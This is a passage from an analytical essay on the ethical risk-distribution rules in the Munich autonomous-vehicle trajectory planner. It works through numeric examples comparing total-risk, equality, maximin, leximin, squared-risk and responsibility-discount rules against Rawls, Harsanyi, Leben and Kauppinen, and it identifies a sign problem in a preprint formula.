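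An experiment in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (Wei and Wang, 2023) suggests that the conflict can occur in practice. Wei and Wang added a second total-risk term to the Munich planner and ran it in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on the new term may have been too high. They also changed the network that forecasts other people's movements, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the total-risk term. The 0.34 increase is also small enough to have come from one crash.

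### Dividing by the number of people

The 2021 versions of both formulas had no divisor. Geisslinger and colleagues added one to keep the costs in the same range regardless of the number of road users, so that a given set of weights would have the same effect on an empty road as on a crowded street.

Dividing total risk by the number of people, n, does not change the ranking under the total-risk rule, because n is the same for every trajectory in a planning cycle. But the planner also adds costs for comfort and travel time, which do not shrink as n grows. If the three-trajectory example also included eight pedestrians standing well away from the road, with zero risk on every trajectory, the total for trajectory 1 would still be 0.0022, but the average would fall from 0.0011 to 0.00022. The risk to the cyclist and the occupant would then count a fifth as much against comfort and travel time.

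This can change what the car does. Suppose a slower trajectory would cut the total risk from 0.0022 to 0.0012, but the delay would add 0.0003 to the score. With only the cyclist and the occupant present, slowing down lowers the average risk by 0.0005, which outweighs the delay. With the eight pedestrians included, it lowers the average by only 0.0001, so the car keeps its speed. A car with longer-range sensors would detect more bystanders and so drive less cautiously around the same cyclist.

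The average also doesn't depend on how many people are in danger. The cost is the same whether ten people or two each face a risk of 0.0011, although the expected number of injuries is five times as high with ten. This is an odd result for a rule justified mainly by the idea that the number of people harmed matters. The limit on acceptable risk is unaffected because it applies to each person's risk before averaging. Below that limit, however, the rule does not favour slowing down any more for ten people than for two.

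Bystanders affect the equality rule differently, because each one adds new pairs to compare. In the example, adding one pedestrian at zero risk reverses the rule's choice. The average gap becomes 0.0013 on trajectory 1, 0.0017 on trajectory 2 and 0.0020 on trajectory 3, so both the equality rule and the total-risk rule now select trajectory 1. If almost everyone in view is at zero risk, most of the nonzero gaps equal the risks of the few people in danger, and the trajectory with the smallest average gap tends to have the smallest total risk. The equality rule is therefore most likely to level down on quiet roads, where there are only one or two people to compare.

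Under the total-risk rule, an undivided sum, or a fixed divisor such as ten, would stop safe bystanders from diluting the risk. The result would then grow with the number of people in danger and would not depend on how many were safe. Designers would have to retune the weights, and the car would drive more slowly through crowds, which is reasonable if the people in them are at risk. Leaving safe bystanders out of the calculation would also stop the dilution, but the equality rule would then favour trajectory 2 again unless the planner had already discarded that trajectory.

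## Protecting the person who could be worst off

Under the total-risk and equality rules, a likely minor injury can count as the same risk as an unlikely severe one. The Munich planner's maximin rule ignores probability and favours the trajectory whose worst possible harm to anyone is least severe. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the rule to the political philosopher John Rawls and describe it as giving priority to the worst-off.

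### Rawls's case for maximin

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which basic rules people would agree to for their society if none of them knew their place in it, such as whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they couldn't favour rules that suited their own position. Rawls argued that they would choose the set of rules under which the worst position is best. For income and wealth, this leads to his difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

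Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only in unusual conditions, which driving only partly meets.

One condition is that the person choosing has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities. Behind the veil of ignorance she does, because she has no information about how likely she is to end up poor. A trajectory planner does have estimates. They may be inaccurate, but a designer who distrusted them enough to ignore them would have to give up the total-risk rule, the equality rule and the maximum acceptable risk, which also rely on them.

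Rawls also required that maximin secure a minimum so satisfactory that the person choosing cares little about getting more. A trajectory can't guarantee a decent minimum, as a just society might, because on a busy road almost every option could lead to a collision that badly injures someone. His last condition is that the alternatives to maximin have outcomes that people could hardly accept. A serious injury is such an outcome, but it can also happen on the trajectory that maximin selects.

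### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in a 1975 article, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she has to fly, and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of flying is death, maximin requires her to keep the dull job, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi added that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

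John Harsanyi accepted the idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own position. But he argued that a person choosing this way should treat every position as equally likely and pick the rules with the highest average well-being, rather than those that best protect the worst off. In traffic, this argument supports the rule of minimizing total risk.

Rawls had answered objections of this kind in 1974 by saying that maximin was a principle for the basic structure of society, not for small-scale cases such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi was unconvinced because he thought basic moral principles should not change with the scale of the case.

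If Rawls is right about the scope of his principle, it doesn't apply to a decision as small as a single manoeuvre. A defender of the Munich planner could reply that a cost function is more like an institution than a manoeuvre, because its designers choose it once and it then affects everyone on the road for years. I think that is correct, and it is a reason to use Rawls's test when choosing between cost functions, but it doesn't follow that the chosen function should apply maximin to every manoeuvre.

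Geisslinger ran the maximin rule on its own through the same 2,000 scenarios as the total-risk and equality rules. Total harm was 27.91 under maximin, 14.90 under the total-risk rule and 20.24 under the equality rule. Harm to vulnerable road users was 5.10, 1.58 and 0.89 respectively. The car's occupants and the people outside it also suffered more harm under maximin than under either of the other rules, so whichever group we count as worst off did worst when the car applied maximin to each manoeuvre. A person behind the veil who had only these results to go on would therefore reject maximin as the car's rule, even if she used maximin to choose between the rules.

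The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because a planner can reduce the worst possible harm by slowing down, and the simulated road users do not brake for a slower car. But the total is almost as high as the 28.68 that Geisslinger measured for a planner whose cost function ignored risk, so the rule can't be used alone.

### The formula and its power

Geisslinger and colleagues write the cost as

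J_M(u) = [max H(u)]^γ, with γ ≥ 1

Here max H(u) is the greatest harm that any possible collision on trajectory u would do to anyone. The formula does not include collision probability.

If the planner used this rule alone, the power γ would not affect how it ranked trajectories, because raising numbers between 0 and 1 to the same positive power preserves their order. The power matters when the planner adds J_M to other costs. Risks are tiny because they include collision probabilities, but harms often are not tiny. Geisslinger explains that he set γ by experiment to bring the average maximin cost into a similar range to the other costs.

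The three-trajectory example from the previous section shows how much depends on this setting. The worst harm is 0.50 on trajectory 1 and 0.30 on trajectory 3, while the average risk is 0.0011 on trajectory 1 and 0.0016 on trajectory 3. Suppose a planner simply adds the average risk to the maximin cost:

| Power γ | Maximin cost, trajectory 1 | Maximin cost, trajectory 3 | Trajectory chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
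| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0024 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.000006 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | less than 0.0000001 | 1 |

When the power is low, the maximin cost determines the trajectory and the average risk has practically no effect, but when the power is high, the maximin cost almost disappears. The change happens between 10 and 11. The power was introduced to put two costs on the same scale, but it also determines whether the cyclist gets the trajectory with the milder possible crash or the one with the lower risk.

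No single power keeps the rule in balance with the average risk everywhere. The average risk in Geisslinger's simulations of the full planner was about 0.00004. A worst harm of 0.5 must be raised to a power of about 15 to fall to that level, but a worst harm of 0.1 only to about 4.4. With a power of 15, the rule has practically no influence where the worst possible harm is 0.1. With a power of 4.4, a worst harm of 0.5 counts for more than a thousand times the average risk. The rule will therefore tend to dominate on fast roads and have little influence on slow ones, including many of the streets where people walk and cycle.

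Li and Okhrin use the same term to train their driving agent and say the power controls sensitivity to the worst harm. They value the rule because it separates frequent minor events from rare catastrophic ones. Separating them is sensible, but the formula does so by giving no weight to how rare a catastrophe is.

### Which unlikely collisions count

Taken literally, the formula includes every collision with a probability above zero. The planner's forecasts never reach zero, so on every trajectory they give an oncoming truck a tiny probability of being in the car's path. If that collision counted, it would usually be the worst one on every trajectory. The scores would then depend mainly on how fast the car was driving towards the truck and hardly at all on how much room it left the cyclist.

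Geisslinger's analysis of the costs is consistent with this. Maximin was the only rule for distributing risk that had a notable correlation with the planner's cost for deviating from its target speed. He attributes the correlation to speed's large role in the harm formula.

A workable version of the rule needs a minimum probability below which it ignores a collision, and the choice of minimum can also determine the result. In the three-trajectory example, the cyclist's collision probability is 0.4% on trajectory 1 and 1% on trajectory 3. If the minimum is 0.4%, the rule gives the cyclist's possible collision on trajectory 1 as much weight as a certain one and selects trajectory 3. If the minimum is 0.5%, no collision on trajectory 1 counts, so its worst harm becomes zero and the rule selects trajectory 1.

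Setting the minimum at zero would not avoid the problem. With Li and Okhrin's collision estimates, a cyclist whom the car is predicted to miss narrowly would be excluded from the comparison, while the Munich forecasts would still include the distant truck.

The published formula gives no minimum probability, and its only condition on the power γ is that it be at least 1. Developers who use TUMFTM's code can check and change both settings, and they should report them along with the weights, because either can change which trajectory the car takes.

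### Worst harm or worst risk

A designer could apply maximin to risk instead, so that the planner looks for the trajectory on which the highest risk to any one person is lowest. In the example, the two versions disagree:

| Trajectory | Worst harm to anyone | Highest risk to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.0020 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |

Maximin over harm selects trajectory 3, while maximin over risk selects trajectory 1. The cyclist has the most at stake in both cases. A collision on trajectory 3 would hurt her less than one on trajectory 1, but it is 2.5 times as likely, and her risk is 50% higher. Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies to the harm version, which would select trajectory 3 even if a collision there were certain, to spare her a 0.4% chance of the worse crash on trajectory 1.

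The result looks even stranger because the Munich planner defines harm as a probability of serious injury. The rule therefore ignores the probability of a collision but fully counts the probability of injury after one. Suppose cars in a fleet face this choice a million times. If they always take trajectory 1, they hit about 4,000 cyclists and seriously injure 2,000. If they always take trajectory 3, they hit 10,000 and seriously injure 3,000. The occupants' injuries are the same either way. It is hard to see how the rule protects any cyclist by choosing trajectory 3.

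Geisslinger acknowledges that ignoring probability can lead to bad decisions and gives an example. In the first option, two people are certain to be in a collision, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5. In the second, each has a 50% chance of a collision with a harm of 1. The maximin rule selects the first option. In the planner's units, that option gives one person a 60% chance of a serious injury and the other a 50% chance. The second option would have given each of them a 50% chance, so the rule makes one person worse off and nobody better off.

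Trajectory 3 is easier to defend if harm measures how bad an injury is. If 0.50 stood for death and 0.30 for a broken leg, the fleet would be exchanging 4,000 deaths for 10,000 broken legs, and many people would accept that. A planner can give very severe harm extra but limited weight and still account for probability, for example by squaring the harm before multiplying it by the probability. The cyclist's score is then 0.004 × 0.50² = 0.0010 on trajectory 1 and 0.010 × 0.30² = 0.0009 on trajectory 3, so trajectory 3 still wins. But if her collision probability on trajectory 3 rose above about 1.1%, trajectory 1 would win.

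### Fairness before and after the fact

Philosophers distinguish between judging a choice *ex ante*, by the prospects it gives each person beforehand, and judging it *ex post*, by how people end up. Maximin over risk is an ex ante rule that selects the trajectory on which the person with the worst prospects fares best. The result can be justified to the cyclist on the grounds that every alternative would have left someone at least as exposed as she was.

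Maximin over harm seems to take the ex post view, since it focuses on the condition of the person who is hurt. But an ex post judgement can still take probability into account. For each possible outcome, a planner could work out who would be worst off, how badly they would be harmed and how likely the outcome is, and then minimise the expected harm to whoever is worst off. If the two collisions in the example are independent, this expected harm is 0.0022 for trajectory 1, 0.0050 for trajectory 2 and 0.0032 for trajectory 3, so trajectory 1 again has the lowest. The preference for trajectory 3 therefore comes from leaving out the probabilities, which a designer who cares most about outcomes doesn't need to do.

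The two views conflict when a planner can spread risk across many people. Suppose the alternative to trajectory 1 exposed ten pedestrians to a risk of 0.0019 each and nobody else to any. A planner using maximin over risk would choose this alternative, because 0.0019 is less than the cyclist's 0.0020. But the chance that somebody is seriously injured would rise about ninefold, from about 0.2% to 1.9%. No pedestrian would have a stronger complaint beforehand than the cyclist would have had, but a low risk beforehand does not make the injury less serious for whoever suffers it.

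The ex ante view is natural for a single manoeuvre because a planner has to act before anyone knows who will be hurt. But a manufacturer or regulator may be looking at a whole fleet, where small risks add up over millions of manoeuvres to a fairly predictable number of injuries. At that level, it makes little sense to say that nobody was exposed to much danger.

### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a version of maximin for unavoidable crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action open to it, then chooses the action whose lowest probability is highest. If actions tie, it compares their next lowest probabilities, and so on. If they tie on every comparison, it chooses at random. Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that self-interested people bargaining from a fair position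 would use maximin. In *Ethics for Robots*, he argues more broadly that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings, and that Rawls's theory, which leads to maximin, should guide the design of such algorithms.

Leben's rule compares probabilities of survival, which already reflect how likely each person is to be hit and how dangerous the impact would be. It is therefore closer to maximin over risk than to the Munich formula, and remote possibilities do not determine its choice. However, it can accept many more expected deaths to give the worst-off person a slightly better chance of survival, as a worked example in Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) shows. Four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it hits them and each has a 5%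 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance. Anyone not in the collision has a 99% chance. Leben's algorithm brakes because the lowest chance of survival is then 5% rather than 1%. Braking leads to about 3.8 expected deaths, compared with about 1.0 for swerving.

Someone equally likely to be any of the five people would have a 24% chance of survival if the car braked and 79% if it swerved. Harsanyi's argument therefore favors swerving, and it is harder to reject here than in the design of a society. Rawls denied that people behind the veil of ignorance had any basis for assigning equal chances to every social position, but equal chances seem the obvious way to represent not knowing which of five identifiable people in a crash you are.

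The decision is also sensitive to small changes in the estimated chances of survival. If the pedestrians had a 1% chance of survival and the passenger 5%, the car would swerve. The car makes these estimates within a fraction of a second, and an error of a few percentage points could determine whether one person or four are likely to die.

Keeling argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that we have reason to reject Leben's answer. Geisslinger reports the criticism that maximin gives undue weight to the moral claims of the worst-off. The braking example is a clear case of this. The passenger's chance of survival is only four percentage points lower than that of the four pedestrians, yet under maximin this difference outweighs their greater number.

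Philosophical Disquisitions describes two replies that Leben makes to the worry about such results. The first is that how odd the result seems depends on how far one already accepts Rawls, since a person who really did not know which of the five she was might prefer maximin. This reply depends on an assumption that Leben borrows from Rawls and that Harsanyi disputed. The second is that any moral rule, followed consistently, will sometimes give an answer that people find wrong. This is true, but it could be used to defend any rule.

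Leben also considers whether the algorithm would reward carelessness, since it favours the person least likely to survive and a passenger could therefore gain by being less well protected. He answers that such dilemmas are rare, so precautions still help in every other situation. That works for an algorithm that operates only in emergencies, but a trajectory planner applies its rules all the time. It would consistently shift risk towards people who had protected themselves, like Goodall's motorcyclist with the helmet. The Munich planner mostly avoids this because its harm formula does not include helmets or seat belts. The formula does include mass, so people in lighter cars get somewhat more protection. This could be a useful incentive, since lighter cars do less damage to everyone else.

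### Leximin and priority weighting

Leben's way of breaking ties resembles leximin, a rule that compares the worst-off person under each option, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. If two trajectories leave the cyclist worst off and at the same risk, plain maximin ranks them equally, even if one also needlessly endangers a pedestrian. Leximin selects the one that spares the pedestrian. Applied to risk, leximin avoids levelling down, because it never selects a trajectory that makes someone worse off without making anyone better off.

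The choice can depend on how the algorithm handles ties for worst-off. Suppose that braking leaves one person with a 5% chance of survival and four with 90%, while swerving leaves four people with 5% and one with 95%. The worst-off person has a 5% chance either way. Leximin sets aside one person at a time, so it next compares the second worst-off, who has 90% under braking and 5% under swerving, and chooses braking. If the algorithm instead set aside everyone with a 5% chance at once, as the description in Philosophical Disquisitions suggests, it would compare 90% with 95% and choose swerving, even though four people would then have only a 5% chance of survival.

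Leximin is of limited help in a planner. When applied to harm, it still ignores collision probability. Trajectories 1 and 2 in the example have the same harms, 0.50 and 0.20, so leximin over harm treats them as equal even though both people are more likely to be hit on trajectory 2. When applied to risk, it rarely has a tie to break, because calculated risks are almost never exactly equal. A designer could treat risks within some margin as equal, but then one trajectory could tie with a second, and the second with a third, without the first tying with the third.

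Leximin also keeps maximin's absolute priority for the worst-off person. Suppose one trajectory puts a cyclist at a risk of 0.0020 and ten other people at 0.0002 each, while another puts her at 0.0019 and the ten others at 0.0018 each. Leximin selects the second trajectory, which lowers her risk by 0.0001 but raises the others' risk by a combined 0.0160.

Priority weighting gives extra weight to people at higher risk without giving them absolute priority. The planner can raise each person's risk to a power k before adding the results, as with the squares in the previous section. With k = 1 this is the total-risk rule, and as k grows it approaches maximin over risk. Designers can therefore choose how much priority to give, which maximin and leximin don't allow. With k = 2 and risks in units of 0.0001, the total for the cyclist and ten others is 440 on the first trajectory and 3,601 on the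 second, so the planner keeps the first. It would switch to the second, which leximin selects, only once k reached 25.

This table compares the rules on the problems discussed so far:

| Rule | Choice in the three-trajectory example | Ignores collision probability | Can accept needless risk to someone | Lets a tiny gain for the worst-off outweigh any cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin over harm | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
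| Leximin over harm | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin over risk | 1 | No | Yes, in a tie | Yes |
| Leximin over risk | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Sum of squared risks | 1 | No | No | No |

Li and Okhrin suggest another way to give vulnerable road users priority, by multiplying their risk and harm by a fixed factor, though in their own tests they treated everyone equally. A fixed factor is easy to explain to the public, but it depends on a person's group rather than on how much danger she is in. With a factor of 3, lowering a pedestrian's risk from 0.0002 to 0.0001 would count for more than lowering a driver's from 0.0100 to 0.0098, although the driver is in far greater danger and would gain twice as much. If the risks are squared instead, the driver's reduction counts for more. Squaring still usually helps pedestrians and cyclists, because the harm formula gives them higher risks in the same collision.

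Squaring has drawbacks. It magnifies forecast errors, so if the planner overestimates one person's risk by a factor of two, that person's score is four times too high. Squared risks are also so small that the weight on risk relative to comfort and travel time would need resetting. No theory determines which power to use, and choosing between 2 and 3 means deciding how much extra danger other people should accept to protect the person most exposed.

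## Giving less weight to those who create the danger

Squaring the risks gives extra protection to whoever is most exposed, regardless of how they came to be exposed. A man who jumps a barrier into traffic on a dare gets the same extra protection as someone who trips off the pavement. The Munich planner's fourth rule accounts for the cause of the danger through a responsibility discount, which reduces the weight of a person's risk when the planner classifies that person as responsible for it.

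### The argument from liability

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that when a crash is unavoidable, people who chose to create the danger should bear more of the risk than people who were just unlucky. In his main example, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can either hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards Sven, even though that would endanger one person instead of three.

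The argument borrows from the ethics of self-defence, especially the work of Jeff McMahan. A person is liable to a harm if she has lost the right not to suffer it because of something she did. She need not deserve the harm or even be blameworthy. The students don't deserve to die, but their choice means somebody has to face a risk, and Kauppinen thinks it unfair to pass that risk to Sven.

In a second version of the case, three marathon runners follow misleading signs off the closed course and jump a barrier in front of a car. They had no way of knowing about the traffic, so they keep their rights, and the driver should now steer towards the one pedestrian. Because causing the danger isn't enough to lose these rights, Kauppinen sets three conditions for being at least minimally responsible. The person was in a position to know that her action created a non-negligible risk of such a situation,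 she could have done something else without unreasonable burden to herself or others, and she acted voluntarily.

One objection is that the students, unlike an attacker in a case of self-defence, threaten nobody; the truck is the threat. Kauppinen accepts the difference but replies that the underlying principle, that people shouldn't shift the burdens of their choices onto others, applies at least as well to distributing accidental harm. This is a convincing reason to favour Sven, but it is less clear how strongly to favour him, since three people could die for a moment's carelessness. Kauppinen says that other moral considerations can override liability and that the shift in risk should ideally reflect the degree of liability, but he does not say how many careless people it would take to outweigh one careful one.

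### Rules, weight and the choice to travel

A road user might be responsible for danger because she broke a rule, because she brought a heavy vehicle onto the road, or because she chose to make a trip that benefits her. Different people can be responsible on different grounds. If a cyclist runs a red light in front of a truck, the cyclist broke the rule, but the truck's weight makes the mistake deadly.

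Geisslinger argues that a planner should take rule violations into account because traffic depends on trust, and rules let people rely on one another as long as they behave properly themselves. He also suggests describing the principle as a duty to avoid collisions, which a right-of-way rule assigns to one party, because attaching consequences to bad behaviour could look like punishment.

Geisslinger and colleagues give every motorised road user a small amount of responsibility that depends on its mass, even when everyone obeys the rules, because, they argue, there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles. TUM (2023), the university's announcement of the planner, gives the example of a truck, which can seriously damage others but often suffers little itself. The harm formula already assigns the truck driver a low risk because the truck protects them. The responsibility discount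 makes this risk count for even less, which further favours keeping to the truck's side when the car is between a truck and a cyclist.

But the discount is based on the vehicle's mass and reduces the weight given to the people inside. A schoolchild on a bus would get a larger discount than a man driving alone in a small car, although she adds much less to the traffic. Dividing the vehicle's mass by the number of passengers would be fairer, but the autonomous car can't count the passengers in other vehicles.

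Kauppinen's argument for placing more risk on the user of an autonomous car depends on the user's choice to travel. In his example, Jerry's well-maintained car goes out of control through freak circumstances and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or drive into a ravine with Jerry inside. Unlike Janey, Jerry chose an activity that he knew might endanger others. A human driver might be permitted to save herself, but a programmer has no special tie to either person. Kauppinen concludes that the programmer should by default direct the larger share of the risk to Jerry.

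Because Jerry was careful, his degree of liability is low, so ideally he and Janey would share the burden. They can't share one death, but the car could choose between them at random, which a human driver couldn't do in an emergency. As an illustration, Kauppinen suggests a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey.

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that users are responsible in this way, because the user whose car crashes did nothing different from every other user and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may remove blame without removing liability, since the user still knew that the trip might put someone in danger. Another objection is that Janey also made a choice, because she could have sunbathed further from the road. Kauppinen replies that the chance of her forcing such a choice on anyone was negligible, whereas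 the risk of driving a large machine at speed near unprotected people is not.

That reply works for a sunbather but less well for a cyclist in heavy traffic, who knows that she might fall in front of a car and force its planner to choose between her and somebody else. If choosing to travel is enough to make someone responsible, nearly everyone on the road is responsible to some degree. The main difference between the cyclist and the car's passenger is then the car's weight and speed.

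Someone can also benefit from a trip without choosing it, as a child might when her parents send her to school in an autonomous car. Kauppinen would fully excuse a driver who was the only person able to get a heart attack victim to hospital in time, because the consequences of refusing would have been too serious. The Munich planner has no term for either choice or benefit, so it gives less weight to its passengers' risk only on account of their vehicle's mass and any rule the car might break.

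### How the planner assigns responsibility

To decide whether a road user would be breaking a rule, the planner calculates her reachable set, the area she can reach both physically and legally by a given time. She is not responsible for a possible collision inside this set. If the collision is outside it, either she can't physically get there or she would have to break a rule to do so, and in the second case the planner assigns responsibility to her.

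Suppose a cyclist riding at 5 m/s is 10 metres from the stop line at a red light. In three seconds she could travel 15 metres, but the law requires her to stop after 10. A possible collision 13 metres ahead, inside the junction, is outside her reachable set, so the planner would classify her as responsible for it. If the light were green, the set would extend past the line and the planner would not classify her as responsible for the same collision.

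Geisslinger and colleagues list three kinds of responsibility: breaking traffic rules, bringing a heavy vehicle, and what they call the space of actions, which concerns what each party could still do to avoid a crash. In a rear-end collision, for example, the vehicle behind is responsible. They use reachable sets for this as well. However, the formula has only one responsibility value for each person, and they don't explain how to combine the three kinds when several apply.

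The test concerns where a collision would happen, so the planner can discount a person's risk even if she has broken no rule. A pedestrian waiting at a red signal may not legally enter the road, so any collision there would fall outside the set of places she may legally be. The planner therefore discounts her risk even while she obeys the signal, and the car has less reason to leave her room. A defender could say that she would be at fault if she stepped out, but she might trip or be pushed. In a case Kauppinen discusses, two people push a third in front of a car, and he holds only the two who pushed liable. Applying the discount only after the car has detected a violation would protect people who are merely standing near the road.

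### The discount formula

The planner multiplies each person's risk by her responsibility and adds up the results:

J_R(u) = r₁(u)R₁(u) + r₂(u)R₂(u) + … + rₙ(u)Rₙ(u), with 0 ≤ r < 1

It then subtracts this sum from the other risk costs. Setting r to 0 gives no discount, and setting it close to 1 would remove almost all of the person's weight under the total-risk rule. The equality and maximin rules still count her full risk and harm, and the maximum acceptable risk also applies to her undiscounted risk. Geisslinger leaves the values of r to future research, but he thinks running a red light should count for more than failing to indicate.

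Treating responsibility as a cost makes it less absolute than it is in planners that only guarantee the car will never be to blame. Geisslinger cites early investigations suggesting that such planners could put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents.

It also makes the discount weaker than Kauppinen's principle. If we set aside the equality and maximin rules, and the three students and Sven would all certainly suffer the same harm, the total-risk rule compares 3(1 − r) with 1. The planner spares Sven only if r is above two thirds. With ten students, r would have to be above 0.9. Kauppinen's principle presumptively takes precedence over minimising harm, however many people are at risk.

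The preprints contain an error that could reverse the purpose of the discount. In the July 2022 version, Geisslinger and colleagues give the discount the same weight, w_B, as the total-risk rule. The total-risk rule and the discount then contribute this amount to the risk cost:

w_B · [J_B(u) − J_R(u)]

The December preprint prints J_B where J_R should stand, evidently a misprint. In both versions, J_B divides each person's risk by the number of road users n, but J_R has no such division. Together, the two terms give a person's risk the weight

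w_B(1/n − r)

This weight is negative when r is greater than 1/n, which is 0.2 with five road users. The planner would then get a better score for putting the responsible person in more danger, even if nobody else became safer.

In the following invented example, a cyclist has run a red light and has a responsibility of 0.5. The car has detected four other road users, each with a risk of 0.0010 and no responsibility. The last two columns combine the total-risk cost and the discount, with w_B set to 1.

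| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Cost with the preprint formula | Cost with the discount divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cyclist room | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Pass close to the cyclist | 0.0040 | −0.0004 | 0.0012 |

On these two terms, the preprint formula favours passing close to the cyclist, which doubles her risk and helps nobody. An equality rule with the same weight as the total-risk rule would prevent this, because passing close also increases the difference in risk between the cyclist and the others, but it would stop working once r rose above 0.6. The small discount for mass can cause the same problem on a busy street. If a truck has r = 0.05, its weight from the two terms becomes negative when the car detects more than 20 road users.

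Geisslinger and colleagues clearly did not intend this. They write that their choice of weight ensures the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit. They also describe r = 1 as removing all of a person's cost from the total-risk term, which is true only if the formula divides the discount by n.

In his dissertation, Geisslinger warns of a "substantial danger" that the car would deliberately endanger the responsible person, and he divides the discount by n. The weight becomes

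(w_B/n)(1 − r)

which is always positive. The Munich team left the responsibility rule out of its simulations, so the test results don't depend on which formula is right. Anyone who reuses TUMFTM's code should still check the division before switching the rule on.

The corrected formula can still reward the planner for endangering a responsible person. As the section on equality showed, the planner can lower its score by raising the safest person's risk if the equality rule has more than half the weight of the total-risk rule. If the safest person is also responsible, the discount lowers this threshold to (1 − r)/2 of the total-risk weight, which is a quarter when r = 0.5.

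Adding risk, travel time and comfort together creates another problem. Suppose the car's occupants and a jaywalker are the only people present, and slowing down would reduce her risk by 0.0010. The average risk would fall by 0.0005, which outweighs a penalty of 0.0003 for the delay, so the car slows down. With r = 0.5, the reduction counts as only 0.00025, so the car keeps its speed. This leaves the jaywalker in more danger so that the passengers can arrive sooner. Kauppinen's argument does not support this, because it concerns who should bear a risk that somebody has to bear.

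Designers could apply the reduced weight only when no trajectory passes the planner's safety checks. The planner already ignores travel time and comfort in those situations, which are its closest equivalent to Kauppinen's unavoidable crash.

### A child, a fugitive and a road without a crossing

Kauppinen's conditions require information about what people know, what alternatives they have and whether they acted voluntarily, and the reachable set contains none of this. In every case below, the person enters the road illegally, so the planner treats the collision as her responsibility. Kauppinen discusses the first four cases, and the last two apply his conditions to people he does not discuss.

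| Person entering the road | Responsible under Kauppinen's conditions? |
|---|---|
| A student racing home from a party | Yes |
| A marathon runner misled by signs | No, because she could not have known |
| A person running from a terrorist attack | No, because stopping would cost too much |
| A person whom others push | No, because she did not act voluntarily |
| A young child chasing a ball | Probably not, because she may not understand the danger |
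| An adult crossing where there is no crossing nearby | It depends on how far she would have to walk |

The Munich planner leaves age out, so it can't make an exception for a six-year-old who breaks the rules. The car could use height as a rough sign of age, though it would misjudge short adults and tall children. A simpler solution is to never give pedestrians less weight for breaking rules. Reckless adults would then keep their full weight too, and people like Sven would sometimes bear more risk than Kauppinen thinks fair.

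Whether the adult without a crossing nearby should be expected to walk to one depends largely on the road. If the nearest crossing is a kilometre away, using it to reach a shop directly opposite means walking two kilometres, or about 25 minutes. Most people would call that detour unreasonable if the road is empty, but perhaps not if it is a motorway. The law also varies, so walking straight across could be inside her reachable set in one city and outside it in another. Giving less weight to people who cross illegally would most often affect those who live where the authorities have built few crossings.

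Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing Kauppinen on the complexity of moral responsibility and contrasting a careless pedestrian with one who is running for his life. They answer that a planner can only use the information it can reasonably get, and that imperfect ethical software is better than none. This is a fair defence of imperfect risk estimates. It is a weaker defence of giving less weight to those who create the danger, because a planner that didn't do so would give the fleeing pedestrian the same weight as everyone else.

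Kauppinen himself is much more cautious. He thinks that judging recklessness takes a kind of mind-reading that people do fairly well but near-future vehicles could not, so programming them to shift risk towards liable people does not seem feasible. He suggests that society might accept some unjust harm if such cases are rare and the gain in safety is large. Alternatively, human drivers could take over where collisions with people are likely, although he expects this to cause more accidents overall.

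In an emergency, people may have only a small advantage over software in making this judgement. The truck driver in his example recognises the students as partygoers from their appearance and the time of year, when it is already too late to brake. A real driver would have about a second and act mainly on instinct. But if neither people nor software can make the judgement in time, that is a reason to leave it out of the decision.

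### Stepping out because the car will stop

The discount may also discourage dangerous behavior. If pedestrians know that autonomous cars always brake for them, some may step into the road whenever it suits them. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that taking responsibility into account can help prevent this. Kauppinen mentions a similar argument, that people would have less incentive to avoid creating danger if a moral code ignored responsibility, and that this would lead to more harm overall.

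Neither offers data for the claim. Geisslinger and colleagues call the abuse of automatic braking a possible future problem and cite earlier discussions of it, and Kauppinen predicts what would happen if people adopted a different moral code. To test the claim, researchers would need to find out whether people step out more often in front of cars they know are autonomous, and whether telling them about the discount changes what they do.

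The discount may also not deter anyone. A pedestrian who steps out with plenty of room expects the car to stop, and a well-designed planner would still stop it, because her risk keeps a positive weight and braking endangers hardly anyone else. The discount affects her only when protecting her would put others at risk or, in the published formula, delay the passengers or make them less comfortable. She can't see her responsibility value or tell which situation she is in. To deter her, the car would have to brake noticeably less readily for people who break the rules. It would then also brake less readily for the child and the person fleeing an attack, who can't be deterred.

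## Combining the rules and choosing the weights

The responsibility discount is one of four terms in the Munich planner's risk cost. With Geisslinger's correction to the discount, the full formula is

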